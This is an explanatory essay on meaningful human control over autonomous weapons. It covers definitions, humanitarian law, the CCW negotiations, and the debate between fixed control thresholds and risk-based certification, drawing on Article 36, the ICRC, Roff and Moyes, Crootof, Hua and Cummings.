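# Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapons, and the Case for Managing Risk Instead

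## What autonomous weapons and meaningful human control are

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Meaningful human control is the requirement that people keep enough understanding of, influence over and responsibility for such a weapon's use of force. People disagree about what counts as enough, and some doubt that requiring "enough" control is the right approach.

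Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty for restricting or banning weapons that cause needless suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. Its members decide by consensus, so a few states can block a decision. In November 2026, opposition from the United States and Russia, among others, kept the members from opening negotiations on a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The members gave an expert group two more years to draft a text and put off deciding whether it will be legally binding.

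### What makes a weapon autonomous

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, count a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage (attack) targets without human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls these the "critical functions" and divides them into acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. The definition does not depend on how sophisticated the weapon is. A munition that homes in on anything with the right heat signature is autonomous, while the Predator drone is not, because its operators decide on every release of a weapon.

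Autonomous weapons in this sense are already in service. The Phalanx gun on American warships detects, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles, and Israel's Iron Dome does much the same against rockets. Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler (2014), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations*, noted that many nations use such defences under human supervision, because a ship or base may face more threats at once than a crew can handle one by one. These systems have drawn little protest. They fire at a narrow class of objects, usually in surroundings with few civilians, and someone is ready to shut them down.

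Loitering munitions are more worrying. The Harpy NG can fly over an assigned area for several hours, looking for targets that fit given parameters, and then dives on what it finds. Whoever launches it judges the area at that time, but Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that civilians may enter afterwards and that an enemy may deliberately do something unexpected.

Sensor-fused munitions, such as the SMArt 155 artillery round, are the clearest example of how a weapon can "select" a target. *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for CCW delegates by the British non-governmental organisation Article 36, describes the steps. (The organisation shares its name with a treaty provision on the legal review of weapons, discussed below.) A commander picks an area and fires. The munition's sensors search that area for a match with a stored description, such as the heat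 of a combat vehicle's engine. The munition then strikes the first object that matches, with no further input from the commander. The description only approximates "enemy vehicle", and Article 36 observed that a tractor, a lorry or a school bus might fit it too. People therefore control such a weapon by deciding beforehand how narrowly to describe the target, how large an area to search, and how long to let the search run.

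### In, on and out of the loop

These weapons are usually classified by a person's role in each attack. A person in the loop approves each attack, as the crew of a Predator drone does. A person on the loop supervises the weapon and can stop it, as a Phalanx crew does. When people are out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation. For example, a commander who fires a SMArt 155 artillery round cannot stop it once it leaves the gun.

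The labels are handy, but they group together very different situations. The roboticist Noel Sharkey proposed a five-level scale, which Amoroso and Tamburrini adopt with small changes, and "in the loop" covers three of its levels. A person may find the target and start the attack unaided, choose among several targets that a program suggests, or only approve the one target that a program has picked. The last leaves much less to the person than the first.

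The labels also don't show how well anyone decides. Article 36 gave delegates the example of an operator who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. That operator is in the loop but controls almost nothing. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) describe another case in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a primer for an American think tank. A fighter pilot has seconds to decide whether to fire at an enemy aircraft too far away to see. Everything the pilot knows about the target has come through sensors and computers, and computers will guide the missile. Horowitz and Scharre nonetheless hold that the pilot has meaningful control. In both cases a person responds quickly to a machine's signal, but the cases differ in what the person understands about the target, the weapon and the situation, and in whether training has prepared the person to use that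 understanding.

The labels also leave out when people make their decisions. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law writing for the Modern War Institute, imagines a drone that spots an enemy vehicle fifteen seconds away from a residential area and asks its operators for permission to strike. With three seconds left, an operator is still thinking. The drone fires anyway, and six noncombatants die. Trabucco thinks it is too narrow to ask whether that operator was in the loop or on it. Designers had set the limits of the drone's behaviour long before, and a campaign planner had authorised it to strike by itself in remote areas. Unlike the operator, they had time to think. By the same reasoning, a commander who studies a small field before firing a sensor-fused round into it may decide more carefully than the drone's operator, despite being formally out of the loop.

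### The law that applies

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict, whatever the weapon. It binds people and states, so a machine cannot obey or break it. Three of its rules come up repeatedly in this debate.

Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take steps to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing suitable means, and cancelling the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

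Article 36 (2016) traced these duties to Articles 51, 52 and 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions and stressed how much they depend on circumstances at the time. The same lorry can be a lawful target in the morning and a protected civilian object on another road by the afternoon, and no stored description of a lorry captures that difference.

Article 36 of the same protocol obliges states to carry out a weapons review, a legal check of whether international law would prohibit the use of each new weapon, or new means or method of warfare, in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons. Britain was not publishing its results when the organisation Article 36 looked into the matter in 2013. It can be hard to say what counts as new, because a software update may alter how a weapon picks targets without changing anything visible. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017),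 the organisation's paper on how weapons reviews could assess human control, argued that such changes to an accepted weapon should trigger a further review.

### Where the phrase came from

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that weapons systems would "always be under human control". The Ministry of Defence had sounded less certain two years earlier, when it wrote in a doctrine note that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be a small technical step, and entirely legal if the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles.

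A month after the minister's assurance, Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) set the two statements side by side. Nobody, the organisation pointed out, expects a weapon to operate without some human having set some of its parameters. If that is all "human control" means, the minister's promise excludes nothing. Article 36 therefore asked the government to commit itself to "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and named three minimum requirements:

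- Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason for proposing a particular target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects.
- A human operator has to start the attack by a positive action.
- Those who assess the information and carry out the attack have to be accountable for the outcome.

Article 36 called for meaningful human control over "individual attacks". It accepted that one attack may hit several objects, but not that a weapon may move from one attack to the next when each needs its own timely assessment of the target and the surroundings.

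Article 36 left open how much human control is enough. In its 2017 paper, it called "meaningful human control" a "placeholder", meaning that some human control is necessary but its content still needs working out. It had set out the reasoning a year earlier, starting from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a button when a computer prompts them, without understanding what is going on, does not supply the missing control. Some control is therefore necessary, and it must be substantial. "Meaningful" marks a threshold that states have yet to fix. Article 36 readily conceded that "sufficient" or "appropriate" would have left the same gap.

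The phrase "meaningful human control" probably spread partly because it was vague. Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*, an account from a disarmament advocacy group, describes it as the primary point of common ground at the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, in May 2014. But *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, records that while many states welcomed the idea as a basis for discussion, others wanted it developed further. A US official told the Arms Control Association that it was premature to consider where the talks might be leading. The United States already had its own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", from a 2012 Pentagon directive.

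In 2015 about 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The CCW meetings also became more formal, and states handed the work to a Group of Governmental Experts, which now drafts text on these weapons.

UNIDIR noticed as early as 2014 that people were repeating the phrase "meaningful human control" without "over individual attacks", and that some meant control over weapon systems while others meant control over the critical functions. These demands differ. For example, a ship's captain who can switch Phalanx off controls the system, though nobody on board considers each shot. Horowitz and Scharre worried that, without a definition, the phrase would be only a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" and might lead to bad policy if diplomats built on it.

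By December 2025, the experts' working draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), used "context-appropriate human judgement and control" where campaigners would have written "meaningful". Outside the negotiating text, the older wording still appears in the full title of the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a November 2026 appeal to states.

### Risk, and three views of control

Some critics of the phrase "meaningful human control" would rather talk about risk, which is the likelihood of a harm taken together with its severity. At a town swimming pool, for example, drowning is unlikely but very severe. The town can lower the risk by fencing the water, marking the depths and paying lifeguards, but a swimmer may still drown even if everyone does their job. The risk that remains after all the safeguards is the residual risk. The town opens the pool anyway because people value swimming,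 and the amount of risk it will accept for that purpose is its risk tolerance. It would accept less at a paddling pool for toddlers. Risk management is the repeated cycle of identifying, estimating, reducing and monitoring risks, without assuming that they reach zero. The town practises it if it also logs near misses and reconsiders its lifeguard arrangements when it adds a new slide.

The risk of using a weapon depends on both how likely it is to fail and how much harm a failure would do. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a single failure in an autonomous weapon could lead it to engage a large number of wrong targets, so even an unlikely failure could do great harm. They add that militaries differ in their tolerance for risk, depending on their culture and strategic position. Two armies could accept the same estimate of how often a weapon will fail, and only one might deploy it. Unlike swimmers,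 who choose to get into the pool, civilians near a target have no say in how much risk an army accepts on their behalf, however accurately the army estimates it.

Participants in this debate hold three competing views of human control. The first is that human control is a threshold condition, which a weapon or a particular use of it either meets or fails, and that good performance in other respects cannot make up for failing. Article 36 takes this view and wants states to adopt a legal duty to ensure meaningful human control and to prohibit the use of systems without it.

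Advocates of managing risk regard a human supervisor as one safeguard among several, worth having where supervision makes harm less likely or less severe. They answer the first camp that no condition eliminates residual risk. They also object that a pass-or-fail test keeps a weapon at the version that was certified, or officially found to meet stated requirements for stated uses.

Supporters of graded control still want human control over weapons, but think the amount required depends on the circumstances. Amoroso and Tamburrini would let a ship's missile defence run under a supervisor who can stop it, but a Harpy that circles for hours above ground civilians may enter would need a person involved after launch as well as before. Article 36 comes close to this view when it writes that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer time of operation mean less control. It then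 asks states to set a minimum level of control, and it differs from the graded view largely over whether one minimum can suit every weapon.

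## The case for control as a condition every weapon must meet

If weapons are to pass or fail a test of human control, somebody has to say what passing involves. Heather Roff, a researcher on military ethics and technology, and Richard Moyes, the head of Article 36, made an early and detailed attempt. Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper for CCW delegates, began with tools in general. A tool turns its user's intention into an outcome in a particular setting. To control it, the user has to know what they want to achieve, how the tool works and what surrounds it. From this Roff and Moyes drew four elements of human control:

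- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent. It behaves as expected within known limits, avoids catastrophic failure when part of it breaks, and lets its operator find out why it acted as it did.
- The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the weapon and the place where it will operate.
- A person starts the weapon while that information is still current, and there is some way to intervene afterwards.
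- Identifiable people answer for the result, and know in advance that they will.

Predictability depends only partly on good engineering. A commander who doesn't know which vehicles are in the field can't predict what a sensor-fused round will hit, even if it works perfectly. Roff and Moyes therefore look at how predictable a weapon is in a given setting as well as on a test range.

They say "timely" intervention could mean picoseconds or days, depending on the weapon and the harm it might do. Where a weapon acts faster than people can, they allow another system or process to intervene. A defensive gun with an automatic cut-off could satisfy the intervention element, as long as a person had switched it on knowing what was around it.

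Article 36 later turned the four elements into questions for the officials who review weapons. Which military objects match the weapon's stored description of a target, and what else matches it? Can a commander limit the area and time of the weapon's use enough to judge what it may do? Does the weapon report back enough for the commander to decide whether to let it continue? The answers affect one another, since a weapon with a broad target description may need a smaller area and a shorter operating time than one with a narrow description.

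### Before, during and after an attack

Roff and Moyes place these elements in three layers. The first covers everything that happens before hostilities: design, development, purchasing and training. They saw no agreement on the form of control that engineers should build in, and thought it unrealistic to expect responsible design unless somebody outside the industry demanded it.

The second layer of control is the attack itself. A commander weighs what a weapon will probably do in a particular place against the risk of unwanted results. Roff and Moyes put this judgement at the tactical level, the lowest level at which someone has to apply the law. A general's approval of a campaign is not enough, and a human must order each attack. On this view, the planner who authorised Trabucco's hypothetical drone to strike by itself in remote areas exercised some control, but not the control required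 for each attack.

The last layer is accountability afterwards. Military law already holds commanders responsible for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates under their effective control. Roff and Moyes hope to build on that by treating the weapon as the commander's tool, never as an agent. Roff also compares autonomous weapons to the marine mammals that navies use to find mines and divers. If such an animal does harm, its handler may have to answer for failing to train or look after it properly.

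Human control, as Roff and Moyes meant it, consists of processes and rules that people create and enforce. Many people thought it meant that a person must pull every trigger, which Roff called a misunderstanding in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* in 2024. Roff points out that nobody has ever had absolute physical control over a weapon, because slingers and archers lose it the moment they let go. Having a person fire a weapon doesn't make it humane either, and Roff thinks it perverse to prefer an unguided mortar to a more accurate system merely because "there was a human somewhere".

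Campaigners contributed to the misreading. In 2014 Thomas Nash, then a director of Article 36, told CCW delegates that meaningful control required "deliberative moral reasoning, by human beings, over individual attacks", which sounds much like requiring a person to approve every strike. Roff's clarification also makes the test easier to pass than it first appears. Roff describes a hypothetical combat aircraft that flies to given coordinates, assesses enemy threats, chooses a munition, fires and returns home, and says it could be completely permissible. Whether it would be permissible under the 2016 paper depends on whether the whole flight counts as one attack. Roff and Moyes admit that the law does not define the limits of an attack in practical terms.

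### What the human is there to do

A list of elements doesn't explain why a person has to be involved at all. *Filling the Empty Box* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019) derives three functions for the human from the main arguments against autonomous weapons.

Human control guards against malfunction. Machine-learning systems can make bizarre mistakes that a person would easily notice, and situations often arise in war that the designers did not foresee. A person who understands what the weapon is doing can stop an error before it leads to an attack on civilians.

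The human is also accountable for what the weapon does. If a weapon does something that would be a war crime had a soldier done it, the commander, programmer and manufacturer can each say they played a small part and could not have predicted the outcome. A court may then find that nobody had the criminal intent required for a conviction. Amoroso and Tamburrini want rules of control to establish in advance who is responsible for what.

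Finally, the human exercises moral agency. Amoroso and Tamburrini hold that a decision affecting someone's life, body or property should come from a being capable of moral choice, even when the target is an enemy soldier.

Only the first function is meant to make accidents rarer. If a weapon made fewer mistakes than any human crew, the case for a human safeguard against malfunction would weaken, and it might disappear if the crew tended to make things worse. The arguments from accountability and moral agency do not depend on how often the weapon makes mistakes. Amoroso and Tamburrini apply all three functions to every weapon, although they let the amount of human involvement vary with the weapon and its use.

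### Three claims about control and risk

Critics often reply that human control cannot make weapons safe. That reply is effective against some claims about control and irrelevant to others, so it helps to separate three of them:

- Control eliminates risk. A weapon under proper human control will not do unlawful or unintended harm.
- Control keeps risk below a limit. Without it, such harm is too likely or too severe to accept.
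- People must keep control whatever the risk. Even a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers do would be unacceptable without it.

The leading proponents all appear to accept that some risk remains under human control. Article 36 wrote in 2017 that it does not want "absolute control", because people who use today's weapons are already unsure exactly what will happen. Roff and Moyes are certain "that all tools break", and acknowledge that commanders accept some risks up to a threshold.

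The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* (2026) says that militaries already confine most autonomous weapons to narrow uses, but warns that the wrong person or object may still trigger a strike. It adds that hacking, deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapons make these systems less reliable in war than in peacetime.

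The ICRC sets a demanding standard for the commander's judgement, but a commander could meet it and still see an attack go wrong. The same paper does say that commanders must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" comply with the law, which sounds like a promise of zero risk. But the ICRC asks them to account only for changes that are reasonably foreseeable, and a lawful strike can still kill civilians because proportionality forbids only excessive harm.

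The ICRC argues that control keeps risk below a limit. In an August 2026 advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that pose an "unacceptable risk" of violating humanitarian law and to restrict the rest. Al-Monitor (2026) quoted an ICRC official who stressed that the organisation did not want to ban all autonomous weapons. The official said the "biggest risks" came from weapons whose effects their operators cannot adequately predict and weapons that target people.

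The argument for the second ban is explicitly about likelihood. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of unlawful harm, including to soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It therefore concludes that states should prohibit such weapons "in all circumstances". So a flat prohibition can rest on an argument about risk, without assuming that every use of the weapon would cause unlawful harm.

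The ICRC argues that swarms built on machine learning would probably be unlawful by nature, partly because people could predict their behaviour only in terms of probabilities. Roff observes that the same is true of any weapon's effects. The ICRC may well be right that a learning swarm is much harder to anticipate than an artillery shell, but that is a difference of degree. The ICRC would therefore need to explain how much risk is too much, which it has not done.

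Article 36 relies mainly on the claim that people must keep control regardless of the risk. It wrote in 2017 that its case for a new legal duty did not depend on what future technology would be able to do. It feared a "moral deficit" in the use of force and the loss of humans' role as the people whom the law addresses, and better sensors would not resolve either concern.

The ICRC makes this claim alongside its argument about risk. In its position paper, it insists that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine. L'Osservatorio, an Italian research centre on civilian victims of conflict, summarised an ICRC meeting that defended a "minimum level of human control" on the grounds of human agency, dignity and moral responsibility. The ICRC (2026) used the title of its president's statement to the UN Security Council that November to declare that no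 weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control".

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, also treats the loss of control as a wrong in itself. Crootof's law article *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) quotes two Human Rights Watch publications. In one, the organisation says the moral and legal problem is that these weapons can choose targets without meaningful human control. In the other, it argues that a duty of control would let courts impose liability and so close the gap in accountability. Neither argument depends on how often the weapon errs. Human Rights Watch also cares about safety, and its *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that inaction by states would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". That warning is a reason for having a treaty, but it does not commit the organisation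 to any view of how much risk human control removes.

Crootof doubts that control would close the gap. A trained and well-informed operator might deploy a thoroughly tested weapon that does something terrible and unexpected. Nobody acted wilfully, so nobody is guilty under existing international criminal law, even though it is clear who was in control.

These proponents can therefore concede, without weakening their case, that no condition eliminates residual risk. The ICRC's argument that certain weapons are too dangerous depends heavily on evidence about performance. If trials showed that a weapon rarely struck the wrong people under realistic conditions, the argument would be weaker for that weapon. Such trials would not affect Article 36's main argument, which critics have to answer on moral and legal grounds.

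### Why a fixed minimum

Those who want human control to be a condition every weapon must meet think it should work like the rule of distinction in the law of war, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants whatever the military advantage. Someone could agree that control reduces risk and still prefer to weigh it against other things case by case, as the rule of proportionality weighs civilian harm against military advantage.

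One reason to make control a condition for every weapon is that a fixed rule is clearer than a case-by-case estimate. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian bus briefly carries soldiers, and an autonomous weapon launched while the bus is a lawful target may reach it after the bus has returned to its ordinary route. A commander could try to estimate the chances of this before each launch. The ICRC would instead limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, because their status is much less likely to change between launch and strike. Engineers can design for that rule years before anyone knows where the weapon will be used.

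Fixed conditions might also be easier to verify, though this argument is weaker. Roff and Moyes note that much of what people know about autonomous weapons is either classified or speculative, so outsiders have little chance of checking an army's private estimate of risk. An inspector with access to a weapon's design might be able to settle the simpler question of whether its target description represents a human being. But human control also depends on how large an area the commander chooses, how long the weapon runs and what the commander knows, which an inspector can't learn from the hardware. Article 36 relies on each state's own reviewers, and argues that without a legal duty of control they have no specific basis for asking about it. Such a duty would make reviewers ask about control, but it wouldn't give other states access to their findings.

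The best reason to require human control of every weapon, rather than weigh it against other considerations, is that standards based on weighing tend to loosen under pressure. Roff and Moyes worry particularly about the word "attack", because the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to each attack. Suppose an army sends a hundred drones over a province for a week and calls the whole operation one attack. Its commander could then claim to have met those duties with a single judgement on the first morning, knowing almost nothing about what the drones would find on the sixth day. The army would have broken no rules as it understood them. Roff and Moyes want a requirement of human control to prevent such a broad reading of "attack".

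The ICRC addresses the same problem by reading the law differently. It counts each time a weapon selects and engages a target as a separate attack, which begins when a person activates the weapon. Under this reading, the commander of the hundred drones would have to judge every possible strike in advance, and could do so only by severely restricting the drones. The ICRC concedes that lawyers disagree about this reading.

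Some evidence suggests that military practice is changing. According to the ICRC, militaries that have mostly kept autonomous weapons to narrow uses are now interested in a wider range of targets, in loitering munitions for offensive use and in swarms. The ICRC also notes that states first tried to restrict anti-personnel landmines and later prohibited them entirely, whereas they banned blinding lasers before armies had widely adopted them. The landmine case supports the view that restrictions can be too weak, but it also shows that a fixed rule resists erosion only among the states that accept it. Crootof recalls that the United States defended "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, as lawful.

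### Existing law as a floor

A rigid rule may also forbid the wrong things. Crootof supports meaningful human control as an addition to existing law, but warns that some versions of it could weaken the protections civilians already have. She criticizes a definition proposed in 2014 by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts that campaigns on military robots. Under that definition, a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, think actively about the attack, and be able to call it off quickly.

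Crootof describes a commander choosing between a precision-guided munition and a piloted bomber. The munition exposes the commander's own forces to less danger, and its accuracy lets it use less explosive force, so it will often harm fewer civilians. A strict requirement for human control could lead the commander to choose the bomber instead. Crootof concludes that distinction, proportionality and precaution should be minimum requirements, and that states should reject any definition of meaningful human control that accepts more danger to soldiers and civilians in exchange for more control.

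This objection to ICRAC's definition is convincing. Taken literally, the definition would forbid the bomber's bombs too, since nobody can call off a bomb that is already falling. The objection is much weaker against Roff and Moyes's account. A commander who picks the target, knows the surroundings and understands the munition can meet their four elements without being able to recall it, at least where the flight is short. Roff's complaint about unguided mortars is essentially Crootof's point.

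A harder case is a weapon that chooses its own targets but harms fewer civilians than any available alternative. The duty of precaution applies to the choice of weapon, so a duty of control might forbid the weapon that precaution favours. Crootof would give up control in that case. The ICRC, by contrast, argues that the existing rules already presuppose human judgement about the particular situation, so a commander who cannot foresee a weapon's strikes has not met the minimum requirement, however good the weapon's record.

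That reply is convincing for unpredictable weapons, but less so for the proposed ban on all autonomous weapons that target people, which the ICRC itself presents as an addition to existing law. A sentry gun in a sealed zone with no civilians might attack only lawful targets for years. The ICRC would still prohibit it, partly because it may not recognise a surrender and partly because such weapons could spread to police forces, criminals and armed groups. Crootof judges control by its effects on the people in an attack, while the ICRC considers everyone this type of weapon might eventually harm. A ban could fail Crootof's test in a particular attack and still save lives overall, though nobody has the figures to show that it would.

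Existing humanitarian law may also provide a weaker minimum of protection than Crootof assumes. If armies can stretch the meaning of "attack", the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution will protect fewer people even though they all remain in force. Roff and Moyes want a duty of human control because they don't trust those rules to hold without it.

### The charge of vagueness

Several states complained at the 2015 CCW meeting that meaningful human control was "too vague, subjective and unclear". Crootof shows how widely its supporters could disagree about what it requires. One state might require a person in the loop, another might accept one on the loop, and a third might say that whoever wrote the software had already exercised control. Crootof cites an observer's report that an American delegate implied something like this last view in 2014.

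Roff and Moyes reply that diplomats fixate on the word "meaningful," which is only a placeholder. They say that where to draw the line is a political choice that no technical definition can settle. Crootof adds that states often agree on a broad principle first and argue about its content later. Existing law already forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature or cause unnecessary suffering, and both rules are clear in extreme cases but open to argument in between.

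The comparison with existing rules is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a legal standard must be precise to be useful, but it is not entirely reassuring. Campaigners argued that anti-personnel landmines were already unlawful as indiscriminate weapons, and the United States disagreed. The general standard did not settle the dispute, so the states that wanted a full prohibition had to write one.

Meaningful human control has also stayed vague for longer than a placeholder should. Roff reports that Moyes privately described it as a "political concept" for bringing states to the negotiating table. By 2024, in Roff's view, a decade of work had brought little clarity, and she complained of "sliding goal posts". This is awkward for people who recommend a threshold for its clarity. Article 36 itself says that its questions for reviewers do not define the point at which control becomes insufficient.

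The ICRC makes more definite proposals. It asks states to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and, for the rest, to require human supervision and limit the targets, duration, area and circumstances of use. An engineer can check whether a weapon's target description represents a person without first deciding what "meaningful" means. Other parts of the proposals still need judgement, such as whether people can "sufficiently" understand and predict a weapon's effects. The proposals are clearer partly because they set different rules for different kinds of weapon instead of one test for all.

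## The objection that an all-or-nothing test freezes a certified weapon

Engineers will probably change an autonomous weapon many times after its first review. Some critics think this makes a pass-or-fail test of human control unworkable. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A weapon either is under meaningful human control or is not.
2. Before an army fields a weapon, reviewers find that it passes.
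3. Their finding covers one version of the weapon, used in the conditions they considered.
4. Afterwards engineers change the software, the enemy changes tactics, and commanders send the weapon to new places.
5. The army must therefore keep the weapon as it was, even as it becomes less suitable, or change it and use a version that nobody has certified.
6. Meanwhile everyone describes the weapon as "under meaningful human control", whether it passed easily or barely, so its users lose sight of the residual risk.

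These steps come from several writers, none of whom makes the whole argument. The first step is the claim in Sahoo's *The Controllability Trap* (2026) that the dominant approach to governing military AI treats human control as binary. This is a roughly fair description of the people who want a threshold. Article 36 said in 2017 that its questions for reviewers were unlikely to produce a "single hard boundary". But Roff, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, holds that a weapon is impermissible if it fails the rules for its use, so the questions have to lead to a yes or a no.

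The ICRC (2019) said that if a weapon learns from its surroundings after activation and changes how it functions, deploying it would in effect invalidate the legal review done before its introduction. The ICRC raised this problem while calling for internationally agreed limits on autonomy.

In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, two US Army officers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, use a scenario from a May 2025 symposium to show why armies can't leave their weapons unchanged. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and an autonomous weapon's sensors stop recognising the tanks. The weapon needs new software, perhaps within hours. But under Army rules, a substantial change to a fielded weapon's intended use or expected effects invalidates its original legal opinion, and a central office has to review the weapon again. McKee and Colclough call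 that office a "single point of failure" that cannot keep up with the pace of innovation in Ukraine.

The Army's lawyers ask whether the weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category, but they don't test for human control. So armies already have to choose between an outdated weapon and an unreviewed one, and would even if nobody had proposed meaningful human control.

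In the tyre example, freezing the weapon is only a military disadvantage, because the old version misses tanks but is no more likely than before to hit a bus. In other cases, freezing it would endanger civilians. If farmers near the front started bolting sheet metal to their tractors for protection, the tractors might begin to match the weapon's old description of an armoured vehicle.

### Weapons that keep learning

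Engineers can train a weapon's software at a base, test it, and release a version that stays the same until the next update. If a weapon keeps learning in the field, reviewers have no fixed version to examine.

In *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, Hua (2020), a lawyer, accepts that machine learning weapons would be hard to predict and understand, but thinks prohibiting them for that reason would be a mistake. Hua proposes abandoning the principle of "the more control, the better". Additional Protocol I imposes a duty to take constant care to spare civilians. Hua reasons that because this is the duty's purpose, it requires human supervision only where supervision helps to spare them.

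Hua gives two reasons why supervision might not help. One is that supervisors may be unable to follow what the weapon is doing. If a weapon runs on simple if-then rules, a supervisor may notice an irregular step and stop the attack. But a learning weapon may process far more data than a person can, in less time, by a method that even its designers can't explain. Engineers are working on software that explains its outputs, but Hua points out that such explanations simplify what happened and take time to read.

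Supervisors may also overrule decisions that were right. Hua draws an analogy to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go only by playing against itself and found moves that human players would not have considered. A weapon trained in a similar way might choose a strike that looks wrong to its supervisor but is the least harmful one available.

Hua imagines a weapon that plans to strike target X, which would kill ten civilians. The supervisor overrides it and picks target Y, which looks more lawful because it resembles a familiar situation. Hua writes that Y leads to fewer than ten civilian deaths, but this must be a slip, because the override would then have saved lives. The argument works only if striking Y kills more than ten. Hua concludes that the duty of constant care would require the army to insulate the weapon from human override.

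The example assumes the weapon is right, but a supervisor who sees a surprising plan has no way to tell whether it is brilliant or a malfunction. Go, unlike war, also has fixed rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice. Engineers could let a weapon fight millions of simulated battles, but they would have to show that the simulated civilians behave like real ones. Hua is writing about future weapons, and concedes that preparing one for every eventuality might take an impossibly large set of data.

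Hua would still keep a pass-or-fail test, but with a different standard. Building on the work of another lawyer, Alan Schuller, Hua asks whether it is reasonably predictable that the weapon will comply with humanitarian law, and adds that designers should make compliance as likely as feasible. Reasonable predictability is a minimum that a weapon could meet on the day of the review but no longer meet after a month of learning.

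Schuller's version partly answers the objection, because it requires predictability only in the behaviour that matters for legal compliance. Engineers could let a drone learn better search routes while locking its description of a target and its minimum distance from civilians. They would deliberately freeze part of the weapon so that the legal finding remained valid while the rest changed.

### Certifying the weapon instead of demanding control

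M. L. Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, would drop the demand for control and concentrate on certification. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she calls meaningful human control ill-defined and "possibly a red herring". As evidence, she cites two disasters in which people made the decisions.

In 1994, American F-15 pilots patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation found that 130 human errors had contributed. In 1999, the US Air Force bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with a GPS-guided munition, killing three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away. The Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the officials who reviewed the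 target missed the mistake.

Cummings proposes two layers of certification. Senior officials would certify that a target is legitimate under specified conditions. Manufacturers and armed forces would have to prove, through rigorous testing, that the weapon identifies and engages that kind of target better than people do in similar circumstances. She also wants the United States to stop indemnifying weapon makers against battlefield accidents.

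In her view, the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard for buildings, bridges and other fixed, well-mapped targets. In 2019 she thought no weapon relying on machine learning to recognise moving targets came close to meeting it. She showed that image-recognition software could misidentify a school bus lying on its side, and objects on a battlefield often lie at odd angles. For moving targets, she wanted people to stay in control until the technology improved.

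The first layer is itself a form of human control. Cummings writes that the most meaningful control over offensive weapons is deciding in advance which targets to attack and under what conditions, and Roff and Moyes would agree with much of that. But they also want some possibility of intervention after launch, while Cummings thinks a pilot with seconds to redirect a bomb, under stress and possibly under fire, is likely to make mistakes.

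The embassy bombing supports Cummings's criticism of human decision-makers better than it supports her remedy. The munition flew to the coordinates it was given, so even the most rigorous test of the weapon would not have saved anyone. The mistake was in the choice of target, which she would leave to people. She acknowledges that people will sometimes choose wrongly, but says it is at least clear who is accountable.

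Cummings's certificate could also freeze a weapon at the tested version, because it would be a pass-or-fail finding based on that version's results. If engineers retrain the software, those results no longer show that the weapon outperforms people. The results may also stop being informative without any change to the software, for example if the enemy hangs tyres on its tanks.

In one respect a certificate of performance is more fragile than a finding about human control. Suppose that an update changes only how a weapon recognises vehicles. The commander can still limit the search area, set a time limit and call the weapon back, so that part of the finding about control survives. Every measured error rate is out of date. (Reviewers of human control would have some work to do as well, since they would need to ask again what the weapon might mistake for a target.)

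Cummings admits that nobody has yet worked out how to certify such systems, military or civilian. Engineers can't predict when a recognition program will misidentify something, particularly in conditions they didn't foresee. Until they can, certifying an updated weapon will be about as hard as certifying the original.

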